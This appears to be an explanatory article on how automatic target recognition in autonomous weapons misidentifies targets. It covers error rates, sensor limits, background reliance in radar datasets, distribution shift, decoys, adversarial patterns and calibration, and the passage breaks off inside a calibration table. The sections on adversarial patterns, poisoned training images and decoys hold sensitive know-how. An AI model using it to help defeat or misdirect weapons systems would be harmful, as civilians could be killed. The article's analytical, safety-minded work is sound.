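# Target misidentification in autonomous weapons: recognition errors, confidence thresholds and fail-safe design

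## Autonomous weapons, target recognition and the kinds of error

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It relies on automatic target recognition (ATR), software that finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to target classes such as "tank" or "radar". Misidentification occurs when the software assigns an object to the wrong class, for example by classifying a civilian lorry as a "military vehicle". If the weapon then attacks the lorry, the result is an unintended engagement, which is an attack on a person or object that the operator did not intend to attack.

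Such weapons are older than modern AI. The US Navy has had a ship's gun with an automatic mode since 1980. ATR on cheap drones is newer, but *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 report by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes it as already routine in Ukraine. Even specialists use the word "autonomous" loosely. The report says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything by itself, from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but it later says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

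### Three types of weapon

No international body has settled on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). American officials use the definitions in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), which also sets rules for testing, approval and use. These definitions classify weapons mainly by the operator's role in choosing targets, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update them.

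The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is the usual example of an autonomous weapon. A loitering munition is a small unmanned aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Operators launch the Harpy towards an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars. Its receiver picks up radar signals, its software compares them with stored ones, and it dives on a match without anyone on the launching side choosing the particular radar.

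A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Some Ukrainian attack drones carry a module of this kind, the TFL-1. The pilot flies the drone by video and marks a target on the screen. The module then provides terminal guidance, steering the drone through the last stretch of the flight, where jamming often cuts the radio link. The TFL-1 is much newer than the Harpy but less autonomous, because a person chooses the target.

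An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person watches and can stop before it does unacceptable damage. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, describes the Phalanx naval gun mentioned above. A sailor normally controls the gun directly. When more missiles or aircraft come in than a person can follow, the sailor switches on an automatic mode, and the gun engages them faster than a human could.

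Many people describe the same three arrangements as a human "out of", "in" or "on" the loop. Horowitz would drop these phrases because they suggest that somebody watches every shot, which is not true even of ordinary guided missiles.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less firm than the definitions suggest. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group, but not a model of tank. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted by reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether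 they are still attacking the group the commander selected.

Misidentification is also a problem for semi-autonomous weapons, including some homing missiles. Some of these missiles lock on to a target only after launch, but the Department of Defense still classes them as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that makes it likely that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. If a bus drives into view at that moment, the missile could lock on to it without a person checking the target.

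### From sensor to attack

A weapon with ATR goes through roughly the same steps whatever its type. Suppose that a drone is flying above a road.

Target recognition starts with a sensor, which may be a video camera, an infrared camera or a radar. It delivers a stream of images, usually along with the drone's position, the distance to the ground and a terrain map.

*Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on automatic target recognition (ATR), describes a two-part design in which a fast first stage detects possible targets by marking everything that stands out from the background. Much of what it marks is clutter, which according to the chapter can be a hot patch of ground or an opening between two trees.

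The second stage, classification, discards clutter and assigns each remaining object to a class, often with a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the detector passes along only the clearest objects, they are easy to classify, and the classifier's error figures make it look more accurate than it is.

Tracking links the object in one image to the same object in the next, so that a label assigned ten seconds ago stays with the right vehicle. When two lorries pass each other, the link can break, leaving the label "military" on the wrong lorry.

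At the decision step, software or a person decides whether to attack. Software may compare the score with an engagement threshold, the minimum probability of a valid target required for an attack, and check that the object is inside the permitted area. During the attack, the weapon steers toward or fires at the location supplied by the earlier steps.

The phrase "the weapon recognised its target" covers three separate tasks. Detecting an object means establishing that something is there. Recognising its class means establishing that it is, for instance, a T-72, a Soviet-designed tank. Identifying it as hostile means establishing whose T-72 it is, and the image may not help with this because some NATO armies have also owned T-72s. *Definitions and Performance Measures* lists the enemy and the NATO T-72 among the cases that do not fit neatly into a tree of target types.

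Engineers do not use the word "identify" consistently. In one American programme, software "identified" a person on foot by establishing that they were carrying a large weapon and not a plank or a farm tool. At the gate of a military base, identifying someone could mean finding out their name. A claim that a system identifies targets with 95% accuracy means little unless it specifies the task.

### Counting the errors

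Testers record a recogniser's answers in a confusion matrix, a table that sets what each object really was against what the software reported. Here is one with invented numbers, for 1,000 vehicles on a road:

| | Reported "military" | Reported "civilian" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Military vehicle** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Civilian vehicle** | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Three quantities follow from it.

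- The detection rate is the share of real targets that the software recognises: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of other objects that it wrongly takes for targets: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- The base rate is the share of real targets among all the objects: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.

(ATR engineers often mean something else by "false alarm rate", namely false alarms per square kilometre, per hour or per image. Their name for the 5% is "probability of false alarm".)

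A detection rate can't be used to judge recognition software without the false alarm rate. Software that reports every vehicle as military has a detection rate of 100%, but its false alarm rate is also 100%.

The two rates don't show how many of the vehicles reported as military really are, which matters most to the people on the road. In the table it is 90 of 135, or two in three. On a road where only 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military, the same software at the same error rates recognises 18 of them and raises 49 false alarms among the 980 civilian vehicles. Only 18 of its 67 reports of a military vehicle are then right, about 27%. Yet its overall accuracy, the share of all vehicles that it labels correctly, rises from 94.5% to 94.9%, because more of the vehicles are civilian and it labels those correctly more often. *Definitions and Performance Measures* warns that an overall accuracy figure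 implicitly assumes that the mix of objects in the test is the mix of interest. If that assumption is wrong, a weapon that tested well can still direct most of its attacks at civilian vehicles.

The table also depends on someone's judgement of what each object was and which mistakes count. In field tests the "truth" is usually the opinion of an image analyst, who can be wrong. If military lorries are on the target list and the software reports the civilian version of the same lorry, *Definitions and Performance Measures* lets each project score this as a correct detection or as a false alarm. It also mentions a third option, a "don't care" class that has no effect on the score. This may be reasonable for a test of image processing, but for a weapon it can remove from the statistics the kind of error that kills civilians.

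### Four kinds of failure

**Attacking a civilian object** results from a false alarm (the lower left cell of the table) that nothing later in the chain stops. If a human supervisor rejects the false alarm, it harms nobody.

**Friendly fire** does not appear in the table, because a friendly tank reported as a military vehicle counts as a correct identification. To measure this failure, testers need separate rows for friendly and enemy vehicles. The weapon also needs a way to tell them apart, such as a radio signal from friendly vehicles or reliable knowledge of where those vehicles are. In a June letter, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. He also raised the possibility of a foreign adversary deliberately triggering incidents by manipulating systems that the military had fielded in haste.

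**Missing a real target** is in the upper right cell, and later steps can add further failures. Missile engineers multiply the probabilities along the chain. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives a simple version, in which the chance that one shot destroys its target is the product of the chance of detecting it, the chance of hitting it, the reliability of the missile and the reliability of the weapon. If each of the four is 0.9, the result is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A miss is not an unintended engagement, and a drone that flies past a tank harms no one, but if a ship's gun fails to recognise an incoming missile, the crew may die. This is why the Department of Defense asks for unintended engagements to fall to "acceptable levels" and expressly does not ask for the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never attacking.

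**Recognising the right object but striking the wrong place** is a measurement error. ATR software reports a target's position as a point, which may be the middle of the object, its brightest spot or the place where it touches the ground, and converts that point into a position on a map. The choice of point matters when the sensor views the target at a shallow angle. If a camera views a three-metre-tall lorry at ten degrees below the horizontal, the line of sight through the middle of the lorry meets the ground about eight and a half metres further on. If the software uses that spot as the lorry's position, the weapon strikes behind the lorry even though the software identified it correctly.

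Test scores can conceal such errors. A common rule counts a detection as correct if

‖p_ATR − p_t‖ ≤ d,

where p_ATR is the point that the software reports, p_t is the true point and d is a distance that the testers choose. A generous d turns location errors into successes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how close civilians are to the target.

### A correct label and a lawful target

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. Attackers may target only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives.

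Target classes do not match these categories. *Definitions and Performance Measures* defines a "target" as any object of military interest, which is sensible for engineering but has no legal meaning. A classifier that labels someone "soldier" is correct both before and after he surrenders, but the law forbids attacking him once he has clearly surrendered and is neither fighting nor trying to escape. Many armies build ambulances on the same chassis as their ordinary lorries, so "military lorry" can be a correct label for a vehicle that the law protects as long as its crew do not misuse it to harm the enemy. If 3 of the 90 military vehicles that the software recognised in the table were protected ambulances, attacking all 90 would be unlawful in three cases, but the detection rate would still be 90%.

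Conversely, a civilian model of vehicle can be a military objective. A pickup truck with a machine gun bolted to the back is one example. An ordinary lorry carrying ammunition to the front is another, although nothing on the outside may show it.

Engineers can narrow the gap with finer classes. They can train software to find the red cross on an ambulance, if the emblem is clean and faces the sensor. ATR developers also work on detecting events, such as people unloading a truck, and one could imagine a detector for raised hands. But people surrender in many ways, and what makes a lorry a military objective may be its cargo or its destination, which no camera on the weapon records. Somebody has to supply that knowledge before launch, by choosing a place and time in which nearly everything that matches the target class is also lawful to attack. (What to do when doubt remains is a separate legal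 question.)

Some targets are far easier to identify reliably than others. A missile approaching a warship, for example, has no civilian equivalent and cannot surrender. Horowitz, who favours wider use of autonomous weapons, finds it easier to imagine a system that is proven to work against enemy ships or planes than one that judges, without human intervention, whether an individual person is a combatant.

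## How target recognition goes wrong

### What the sensor delivers

Recognition software can use only the detail in the image, and from the air there is often very little. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, a lorry seven metres long and two and a half metres wide fills about 23 by 8 pixels, or fewer than 200. This may be enough to show that it is a lorry, but the barrel of a machine gun on its roof is much narrower than a pixel. The features that mark a vehicle as military are often among its smallest, so they are the first to disappear from the image as the distance grows.

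A person filmed from high altitude through a wide-angle lens may occupy only a few pixels, according to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of a decade of research. One standard detector, Cascade R-CNN, performed 50% worse on a set of aerial images than on ground-level photographs. Another, Faster R-CNN, performed 30% worse on a different aerial set.

Weapons that defend against drones also have to find tiny targets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) cites a test in which the best tracking software scored 67.69% on one collection of drone videos but 35.92% on another with smaller targets and more complex scenes. The paper itself studies fog, which earlier tests had neglected. Anti-UAV300, the first large benchmark for tracking drones from the ground, contains only clear-weather video, so a high score on it doesn't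 show how well software will perform in fog.

Infrared cameras work at night because they record heat instead of reflected light. But a vehicle's heat pattern changes through the day. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) point out in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* that it depends on whether the engine has been running, how long each material holds heat and what the weather was like some hours earlier. A lorry with a hot engine may stand out brightly from the road, but after a night in a car park it may be colder than the road.

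Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects along its path. It works in the dark and through cloud, but its images are hard to read. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes speckle as one reason. Each pixel combines echoes from many small surfaces, which strengthen or cancel one another, so even a uniform field looks grainy.

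Layover is another source of error in radar images. It arises because the radar places each echo according to its distance from the antenna. The top of a tree can be nearer to the antenna than its foot, so it appears shifted towards the radar and may overlap a vehicle parked in front of the tree. A building casts a radar shadow, an area behind it that returns no echo, and a vehicle there may disappear from the image.

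Viewing angle matters more for radar than for the human eye. Much of a vehicle's radar image consists of bright points where plates and corners reflect towards the antenna. According to Zhou and colleagues, even a small change in angle can alter which points dominate. They distinguish the depression angle (how far below the horizontal the sensor looks) from the azimuth (the side from which it sees the vehicle). Images of one tank from different sides can differ more than images of two different vehicles from the same side.

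### Too few real examples

Recognition software learns from labelled images, and there are few of military objects. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) gives the reasons: the equipment is restricted, the events are rare, the datasets are sensitive and public sources offer little variety. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) used a dataset of 15 classes of military vehicle, with 24 training images per class.

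Collecting more radar images is slow even when the vehicles are not secret. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a radar dataset of the same name, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain. Eight people spent six months gathering the images, and 14 labellers and two inspectors then worked on them for about four months. Images of an enemy's newest rocket launcher are harder to collect because developers cannot hire one as they can a delivery van.

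In one test on this dataset, each halving of the number of training images lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. A training set with 24 images per class is already many halvings smaller than a large one.

Developers often fill gaps in their training data with synthetic images made from 3D models or with image generators. Eker and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, measured how much this helps. They trained a vehicle detector on real infrared images from three drone datasets and scored it by mean average precision (mAP), a measure from 0 to 100 that combines how many of the vehicles the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well it locates them. The detector scored 63.3 on test images from the same three datasets, 50.8 on an unfamiliar dataset with similar views, and 25.6 on another unfamiliar dataset, filmed by a drone from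 only 5 to 20 metres up.

The team then used image generators to turn ordinary colour photographs from the two unfamiliar datasets into imitation infrared images, and added these to the training set. The best mixtures, which also included plain grey versions of the photographs, raised the scores to 62.4 and 41.6. Real infrared images from the same datasets raised them to 67.5 and 52.3, so the substitutes provided 60% to 70% of the gain from real ones. Grey versions alone reached 59.3 on the more similar dataset, which suggests that most of the gain there came from familiarity with the scenes rather than from realistic heat patterns.

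One generator made the detector worse than no extra images, with scores of 46.3 and 21.1. It sometimes moved the vehicles when it altered an image, so the labels no longer matched their positions. Even the good results required colour photographs from the new setting. The detector had only one class, "vehicle", so it never had to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones.

### Learning the background

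A network uses whatever features separate the classes in its training images, whether or not those features belong to the object. If every picture of a wolf shows snow and no picture of a husky does, the network can score well by detecting snow.

The best-documented military case is MSTAR, a set of radar images that an American research programme collected in the 1990s. *A deep deformable residual learning network for SAR images segmentation* (2023) lists its ten vehicle types as tanks, armoured personnel carriers, artillery, an air-defence vehicle, a truck and a bulldozer. MSTAR has been the main benchmark for automatic target recognition from radar images for more than 25 years. In its standard test, networks learn from images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and classify images taken at 15 degrees. Zhou and colleagues list a method that gets 99.95% of them right.

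Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of grass 16 pixels wide. A network trained to name the missing vehicle was right 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. With a smaller blank square of 64 by 64 pixels, it was right 74.9% of the time.

The vehicle's shadow is unlikely to explain this. At 15 degrees, a vehicle two and a half metres high casts a radar shadow about nine metres long, or 30 pixels. The larger square covers nearly all of the shadow, yet accuracy barely fell.

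Networks trained on MSTAR's radar images can use the grass around a vehicle to help identify its type. The collection details that might explain why are not public, but researchers noticed as early as 2004 that the training and test images share the same backgrounds. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) add that the height, density and moisture of the vegetation all affect its radar echo. They found that the brightness of the vehicle relative to its surroundings varied by class, in much the same way in the training and test images. When they randomised this ratio, networks relied less on the background, but the larger networks still picked up its texture.

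Shaya's experiment shows that the background contains enough information to identify the vehicle, but not that a network uses the background when the vehicle is also visible. An older experiment that he cites gives more direct evidence. Blanking out the background cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as far as hiding the vehicle did (27%). Some of that drop may have come from the blanking itself, since the classifier had not been trained on such images.

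Li and colleagues measured the reliance in another way. They divided each image into three regions (vehicle, shadow and background) and calculated the Shapley value of each, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. For region i it is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of regions, here three, the sum runs over every set S of the other regions, |S| is the number of regions in S, and v(S) is the network's score for the correct class when only the regions in S are visible. In words, φᵢ is the average amount by which revealing region i raises the score, over all the orders in which one could reveal the three.

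Across eight networks, the background accounted for 27% to 50% of the total. In the network with the 50% share, the vehicle accounted for only 27%, yet the network classified 98% of the test images correctly.

*Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026), however, describes a model that relied mostly on the vehicles in MSTAR images and little on their surroundings. Training on more radar data does not reliably stop a model from relying on the surroundings. When Shaya repeated his test with SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, it named the missing vehicle 79.2% of the time, even more often than the network pretrained on ordinary photographs.

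Relying on the background does no harm when a network is tested on the same backgrounds it was trained on, but it lowers accuracy when the terrain changes. Shaya trained a network on ATRNet-STAR images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on images from a city, a factory area and woodland. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. When he blanked out most of the surroundings in both training and testing, accuracy in the new places rose to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the network.

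But those eight points are a small part of the loss, because accuracy still fell from 94.7% to 30.8% with most of the background removed. Some ground remained visible around each vehicle, which may explain part of the drop. *ATRNet-STAR* also points to buildings and trees, which hide parts of a vehicle, weaken its echo or add echoes of their own. Earlier researchers had simulated this by blanking out parts of an image, which does not look like real obstruction. Teaching a network to ignore the background would therefore only partly solve the problem of new terrain.

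### New angles and new places

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. *ATRNet-STAR* measured how several such shifts, one at a time, affected ten recognition methods. The table gives the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a modern general-purpose image network, and of the best method in each test.

| What changed between training and testing | ConvNeXt | Best of ten methods |
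|---|---|---|
| Nothing (matched conditions) | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle: from 15° to 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| Terrain: from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 16.5% | 33.6% |
| Azimuth: from one sixth of the circle to the rest | 21.1% | 29.0% |

Changes in the radar signal lowered scores modestly, while changes in the angle or the terrain lowered them sharply. A lack of training data probably didn't cause these losses, although the matched test used far more training images than the others. The polarisation and depression tests both used 24,361 training images, but ConvNeXt scored 83.1% in the polarisation test and 43.1% in the depression test.

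The matched score also overstates accuracy, because that test divided the images at random. Shaya notes that pictures of the same vehicle from neighbouring angles are almost duplicates, so this puts near-copies of the training images into the test.

Shaya examined the depression angle more closely, keeping the number of training images constant and varying only the angles they came from. Networks trained on a single angle were right 83% to 89% of the time at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over two or three angles did not help. Accuracy also varied widely for the same gap, and at 15 degrees it could be 72% or 37%. Steep views were the hardest to recognize for networks trained at other angles.

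As an aircraft approaches a vehicle, its viewing angle can change greatly within seconds. From a height of 300 metres, a vehicle 1,100 metres away along the ground is about 15 degrees below the horizontal. The angle increases to 45 degrees at 300 metres and about 60 degrees at 170 metres. Software that recognises the vehicle well at the start of an approach may be close to useless by the end. An experimental US Air Force recogniser failed in a similar way when given an unfamiliar view.

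Because the aircraft's depression angle is known, Shaya suggests comparing it with the nearest angle in the training images of each candidate class and passing the case to a human analyst if the gap is large. This partial remedy does not require a better network. It works less well for azimuth, because the software has to estimate from the image which way the vehicle is facing, and it can confuse the front with the back.

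Similar losses occur with cameras. Eker and colleagues' infrared detector lost more than half its score when the images came from a much lower altitude. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that aerial detectors also lose accuracy when the geography changes, and that the cause is hard to identify. In a leading benchmark, DOTAv2, the images cluster in certain places and periods, so differences in buildings, season and vegetation occur together. A tester who sees accuracy fall cannot tell which difference caused it, and so cannot predict how the detector will perform in another place.

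### Unknown objects and civilian look-alikes

A standard classifier assigns each object to a category from a fixed list. If the list contains ten military vehicles and the camera captures a combine harvester, the classifier labels it as one of the ten, unless its developers have added a way to reject objects that fit none of them. Researchers call the problem of handling objects outside the list open-set recognition, and some methods use the classifier's scores to identify possible unknown objects.

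Incomplete training data can cause a similar error even for objects on the list. Shaya trained networks on 40 types of vehicle, 30 with images at both a shallow and a steep angle and 10 with only shallow images, then tested them at the steep angle. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the networks were right 68.6% of the time on the 30 types trained at both angles but only 9.0% of the time on the other 10. They would have done better on those 10 if trained without steep images of any type, which gave an accuracy of 22.4%.

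Shaya's explanation is that the networks learned to associate steep views with the 30 well-covered types, because every steep image in training had shown one of them. The networks assigned 89.5% of the images of the other ten types to one of the 30, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. Filling part of a gap in the training data can thus make the remaining part more dangerous, and the good results on the 30 types would reassure anyone checking the system. Shaya describes these errors as confident misidentifications, but his experiment counted only the labels and did not examine their confidence scores.

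The most worrying error for a weapon is mistaking a civilian vehicle for a military one, and the standard radar benchmarks measure it poorly. The ten vehicles in MSTAR, one of these benchmarks, include a truck and a bulldozer, which count as targets just as the tanks do. A network with 99% accuracy can tell these ten vehicles apart, but that figure does not measure how often the network would mistake a farmer's lorry for the army truck.

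ATRNet-STAR has the opposite limitation, because all its vehicles are civilian. Its creators combined the two sets into a test with 50 types, on which the best method scored 85.2%. This does not settle the question either, because the military and civilian images came from different radars and places, so a network could separate the two groups without using any features of the vehicles.

There are also physical reasons to expect such confusion. ATRNet-STAR groups its vehicles by size and structure because these features visibly distinguish them in radar images. A painted red cross changes neither, so an army ambulance and an army lorry on the same chassis may look almost identical on radar.

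Hughes, a legal scholar who has examined deep learning for target recognition, thinks the deeper problem is that such software cannot understand context. A person may realise that a lorry following a funeral procession is probably not on a military mission, but the software only classifies a pattern of pixels. It can also appear to work as intended when it does not, as did the networks that learned from the grass in MSTAR's images. Hughes accepts that such software could comply with the rules on targeting in very narrow circumstances, but he concludes that fully autonomous weapons should not use it unless developers can make it understand context and explain its decisions.

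### How detector errors become aiming errors

Position errors often begin with the detector. Most modern detectors mark an object by drawing a box around it, and a weapon may aim at the centre of the box. In *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input*, Karlson, Ban and colleagues (2024) used a simulation to study what happens when the box is off-centre.

Researchers took 955 boxes that a detector had drawn in images of a drone and had a simulated gun turret aim at the centre of each. They measured the detector's error as the distance between the centre of its box and the centre of the correct box, expressed in mils, a unit of angle that corresponds to about one metre at a range of one kilometre. They compared this with the turret's own error, which is how far the gun's aim was from the centre of the detector's box when it fired.

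The detector's average error was 0.22 mils, or about 22 centimetres at one kilometre, but the standard deviation was 0.85 mils and the worst errors reached about 14 mils. An average so much smaller than the spread means that most boxes were nearly right and a few were badly wrong. The turret's error had a standard deviation 12 to 18 times smaller than the detector's, depending on where the gun started.

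When two errors are roughly independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add. Here the detector contributed 0.72 and the turret at most 0.005, so nearly all the variation in the final aim came from the detector, and a more precise turret would have made almost no difference.

The confidence score did little to identify inaccurate boxes. Its correlation with the error was −0.29 over all the boxes, and −0.07 among the 712 with a score of at least 0.99. Some boxes with scores above 0.8 were as much as six mils off. When Karlson and colleagues sorted the boxes into five groups by how well they fitted the drone, the groups with higher average scores hit more often, but sorting by fit makes this weaker evidence that the score predicts hits. The score may help in comparing whole batches of detections, but it was a poor guide to whether a particular shot would miss.

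The study probably understates the detector's error, because it tested the detector on the same images it had learned from, and detectors normally do worse on new ones. It probably overstates the effect of that error, because beyond about two kilometres the ordinary scatter of the projectiles outweighed it. The simulated targets also stood still, and every one really was a drone, so the figures cover only errors of position.

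### Decoys, camouflage and adversarial patterns

The errors described so far are accidental, but in war the enemy also tries to cause recognition errors, often lawfully. Hughes notes that camouflage is a permitted ruse because it misleads the enemy without inviting the enemy's trust. Marking an ammunition lorry with a red cross would invite that trust, so it would not be permitted. Developers therefore have to expect deception as a normal condition of use.

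Camouflage hides or alters the features that a recogniser relies on. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* tested recognition of military vehicles under branches, netting and multi-spectral camouflage, which works against more than one kind of sensor. Most of the pictures were close-ups from the ground, so the vehicles stayed easy to find. But similar types were hard to tell apart because the camouflage covered the details that distinguish them. Only 7 of the 15 classes had any camouflaged test images, and just 69 images, covering four classes, showed multi-spectral camouflage.

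Camouflage can cause the software to miss a tank, and attempts to correct this can put civilians at risk. If developers train the software to accept a half-hidden shape under a net as a tank, it will report tanks on less evidence and may then misidentify a farm vehicle under a tarpaulin as one.

A decoy does the opposite, supplying the features of a target without the target. If the software identifies tanks by a certain outline and a patch of heat, it will classify any object with both as a tank. Attacking a decoy wastes a weapon, and if the decoy is next to a house, the attack may also kill the people inside.

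An adversarial pattern is a marking or other change calculated to make a recogniser give the wrong answer, although a person would see nothing unusual or only an odd design. Such patterns are possible because a network does not divide up images as people do. A radar image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 16,384 numbers, all of which can affect the result. Many changes that are too weak to notice individually can add up to a large change in the score if they all push it in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues report that radar recognisers, like other deep-learning systems, are sensitive to such changes. The pattern may hide a real target or make a harmless object look like one. An enemy could use a false target to provoke an attack on civilians or on the weapon's own side, which is close to what Senator Gallego feared.

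Altered training images can deceive a weapon's recognition system before the weapon exists. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* describes tests with images altered to link a background feature to the class of vehicle, a link that occurs unintentionally in the MSTAR dataset. In one version the feature was a single pixel, which blended in so well that someone looking through the images would be unlikely to notice it. The researchers also calculated how much each pixel mattered to the trained model. This can reveal that the model relies on the background, which an accuracy figure cannot show.

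Tests of adversarial patterns are easy to misread because in many of them the researcher edits the image file directly and controls every pixel. A pattern on a real object must still work when the distance, angle and light change, and after the camera blurs the image and the software compresses it. The difference is even greater with radar, because some changes that are easy to make in a file correspond to no object that anyone could build.

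A digital test can show that a recogniser has a weakness, but it tends to exaggerate how easily an enemy could exploit it. A physical test is more realistic but usually covers only a few objects, distances and kinds of weather. If a pattern fails to fool the recogniser in a physical test, a better one might still succeed.

The main defence against deception is adversarial training, in which developers add correctly labelled deceptive examples to the training images. This makes a recogniser harder to fool with similar tricks, but it protects less well against new kinds and can lower accuracy on ordinary images. Combining sensors also helps, because a decoy must then look right to a camera, give off the right heat and return the right radar echo. Deception becomes harder but is still possible, as multi-spectral camouflage shows.

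### Why a second look may not help

Deception makes the error rates measured in tests unreliable. Suppose a recogniser detects 90% of tanks and has a false alarm rate of 5% in tests, meaning that it mistakes 5% of other objects for tanks. That 5% is correct for the ordinary objects in the tests, but nobody chose those objects to fool the software. If an enemy places 100 decoys among 100 tanks, and the software accepts decoys as readily as real tanks, it reports 90 of each as tanks. Half its reports are then wrong, and its false alarm rate for the decoys is 90%.

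Having a weapon look several times and attack only if every look gives the same answer would guard very well against errors if the errors were independent. With a false alarm rate of 5% per look, the chance of three false alarms in a row for the same lorry would then be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

But suppose that one lorry in a hundred has something about it, such as its shape or its load, that fools the software every time. If c is the share of such lorries and q is the false alarm rate per look for the others, the chance that n looks all give a false alarm is

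P(n) = c + (1 − c)·qⁿ.

If the chance of an error shared by every look is c = 0.01 and the chance of a random error on each look is q = 0.04, a single look has a false alarm rate of about 5%. Requiring three looks to agree lowers the rate to about 1%, which is 80 times higher than it would be if all the errors were independent. Requiring ten looks to agree still leaves it at about 1%, because repeated looks remove only the random errors. The agreement between looks may also make an operator more certain of a wrong answer.

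Observing an object more than once helps against errors caused by speckle, gusts of wind or momentary blur, because these can differ from one observation to the next. It helps less against decoys, adversarial patterns that work from many angles, civilian look-alikes and misleading backgrounds, because these are still there at the second observation. Agreement among several drones has the same limit if they carry the same software, since they may all make the same mistake.

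Repeated looks at a target are more informative when they differ, for example when radar is used to check a camera identification or when the aircraft flies round to the other side. But Shaya's results show that accuracy drops quickly as the viewing angle moves away from those used in training, so the view most likely to expose a decoy may also be one in which the software often misidentifies real targets.

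## What a confidence score says and does not say

A weapon could avoid many misidentifications if its recogniser gave low confidence scores whenever it was likely to be wrong, but recognisers do this only partly. A network's score is designed for choosing between the classes it knows, so a high score may mean only that one class fitted less badly than the others.

### From raw outputs to a score

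For each class it knows, a classification network computes a raw output called a logit. A logit can be any number, and a higher one means that the image contains more of the features the network links to that class. The softmax function converts the logits into scores between 0 and 1. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the score of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)].

The table shows invented logits from a classifier with three classes, first for a tank and then for a combine harvester, which belongs to none of those classes.

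| Class | Tank: logit | Tank: exp(logit) | Tank: score | Harvester: logit | Harvester: exp(logit) | Harvester: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 4 | 54.60 | 0.844 | −2 | 0.1353 | 0.936 |
| Lorry | 2 | 7.39 | 0.114 | −5 | 0.0067 | 0.047 |
| Rocket launcher | 1 | 2.72 | 0.042 | −6 | 0.0025 | 0.017 |

Software usually reports the highest score as its confidence. The scores always sum to one because the formula divides each exponential by the total of all three. The harvester's logits are all low, so the image has few features of any class, but "tank" is the closest fit and gets most of the total, which gives the harvester a higher tank score than the actual tank.

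Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 6 to each of the harvester's logits would leave its scores unchanged. The scores therefore don't show that every logit is low, which is the only clue that the object is strange.

Developers can add a class called "other", which helps with the kinds of object they include in it, but they cannot collect examples of everything. They can also score each class separately, so that all the scores can be low at once. However, training does not ensure that the scores will be low for an object the network has never seen.

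### Calibration

A recogniser is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that nine in ten of the answers it scores at 0.9 are right. In symbols, P(answer is right | score = p) = p for every p. The US Army Research Laboratory's *AI research strengthens certainty in battlefield decision-making* (2021) describes the same aim for aided target recognition, that networks should give high confidence scores only when they are right.

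The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort n answers into M bins by score, and in each bin B_m they compare the share of right answers, acc, with the average score, conf:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

Here is an invented test with 1,000 answers and three bins.

| Score | Answers | Average score | Right answers | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
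|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 600 | 0.97 | 528 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.054 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 250 | 0.80 | 185 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| Below 0.7 | 150 | 0.56 | 81 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

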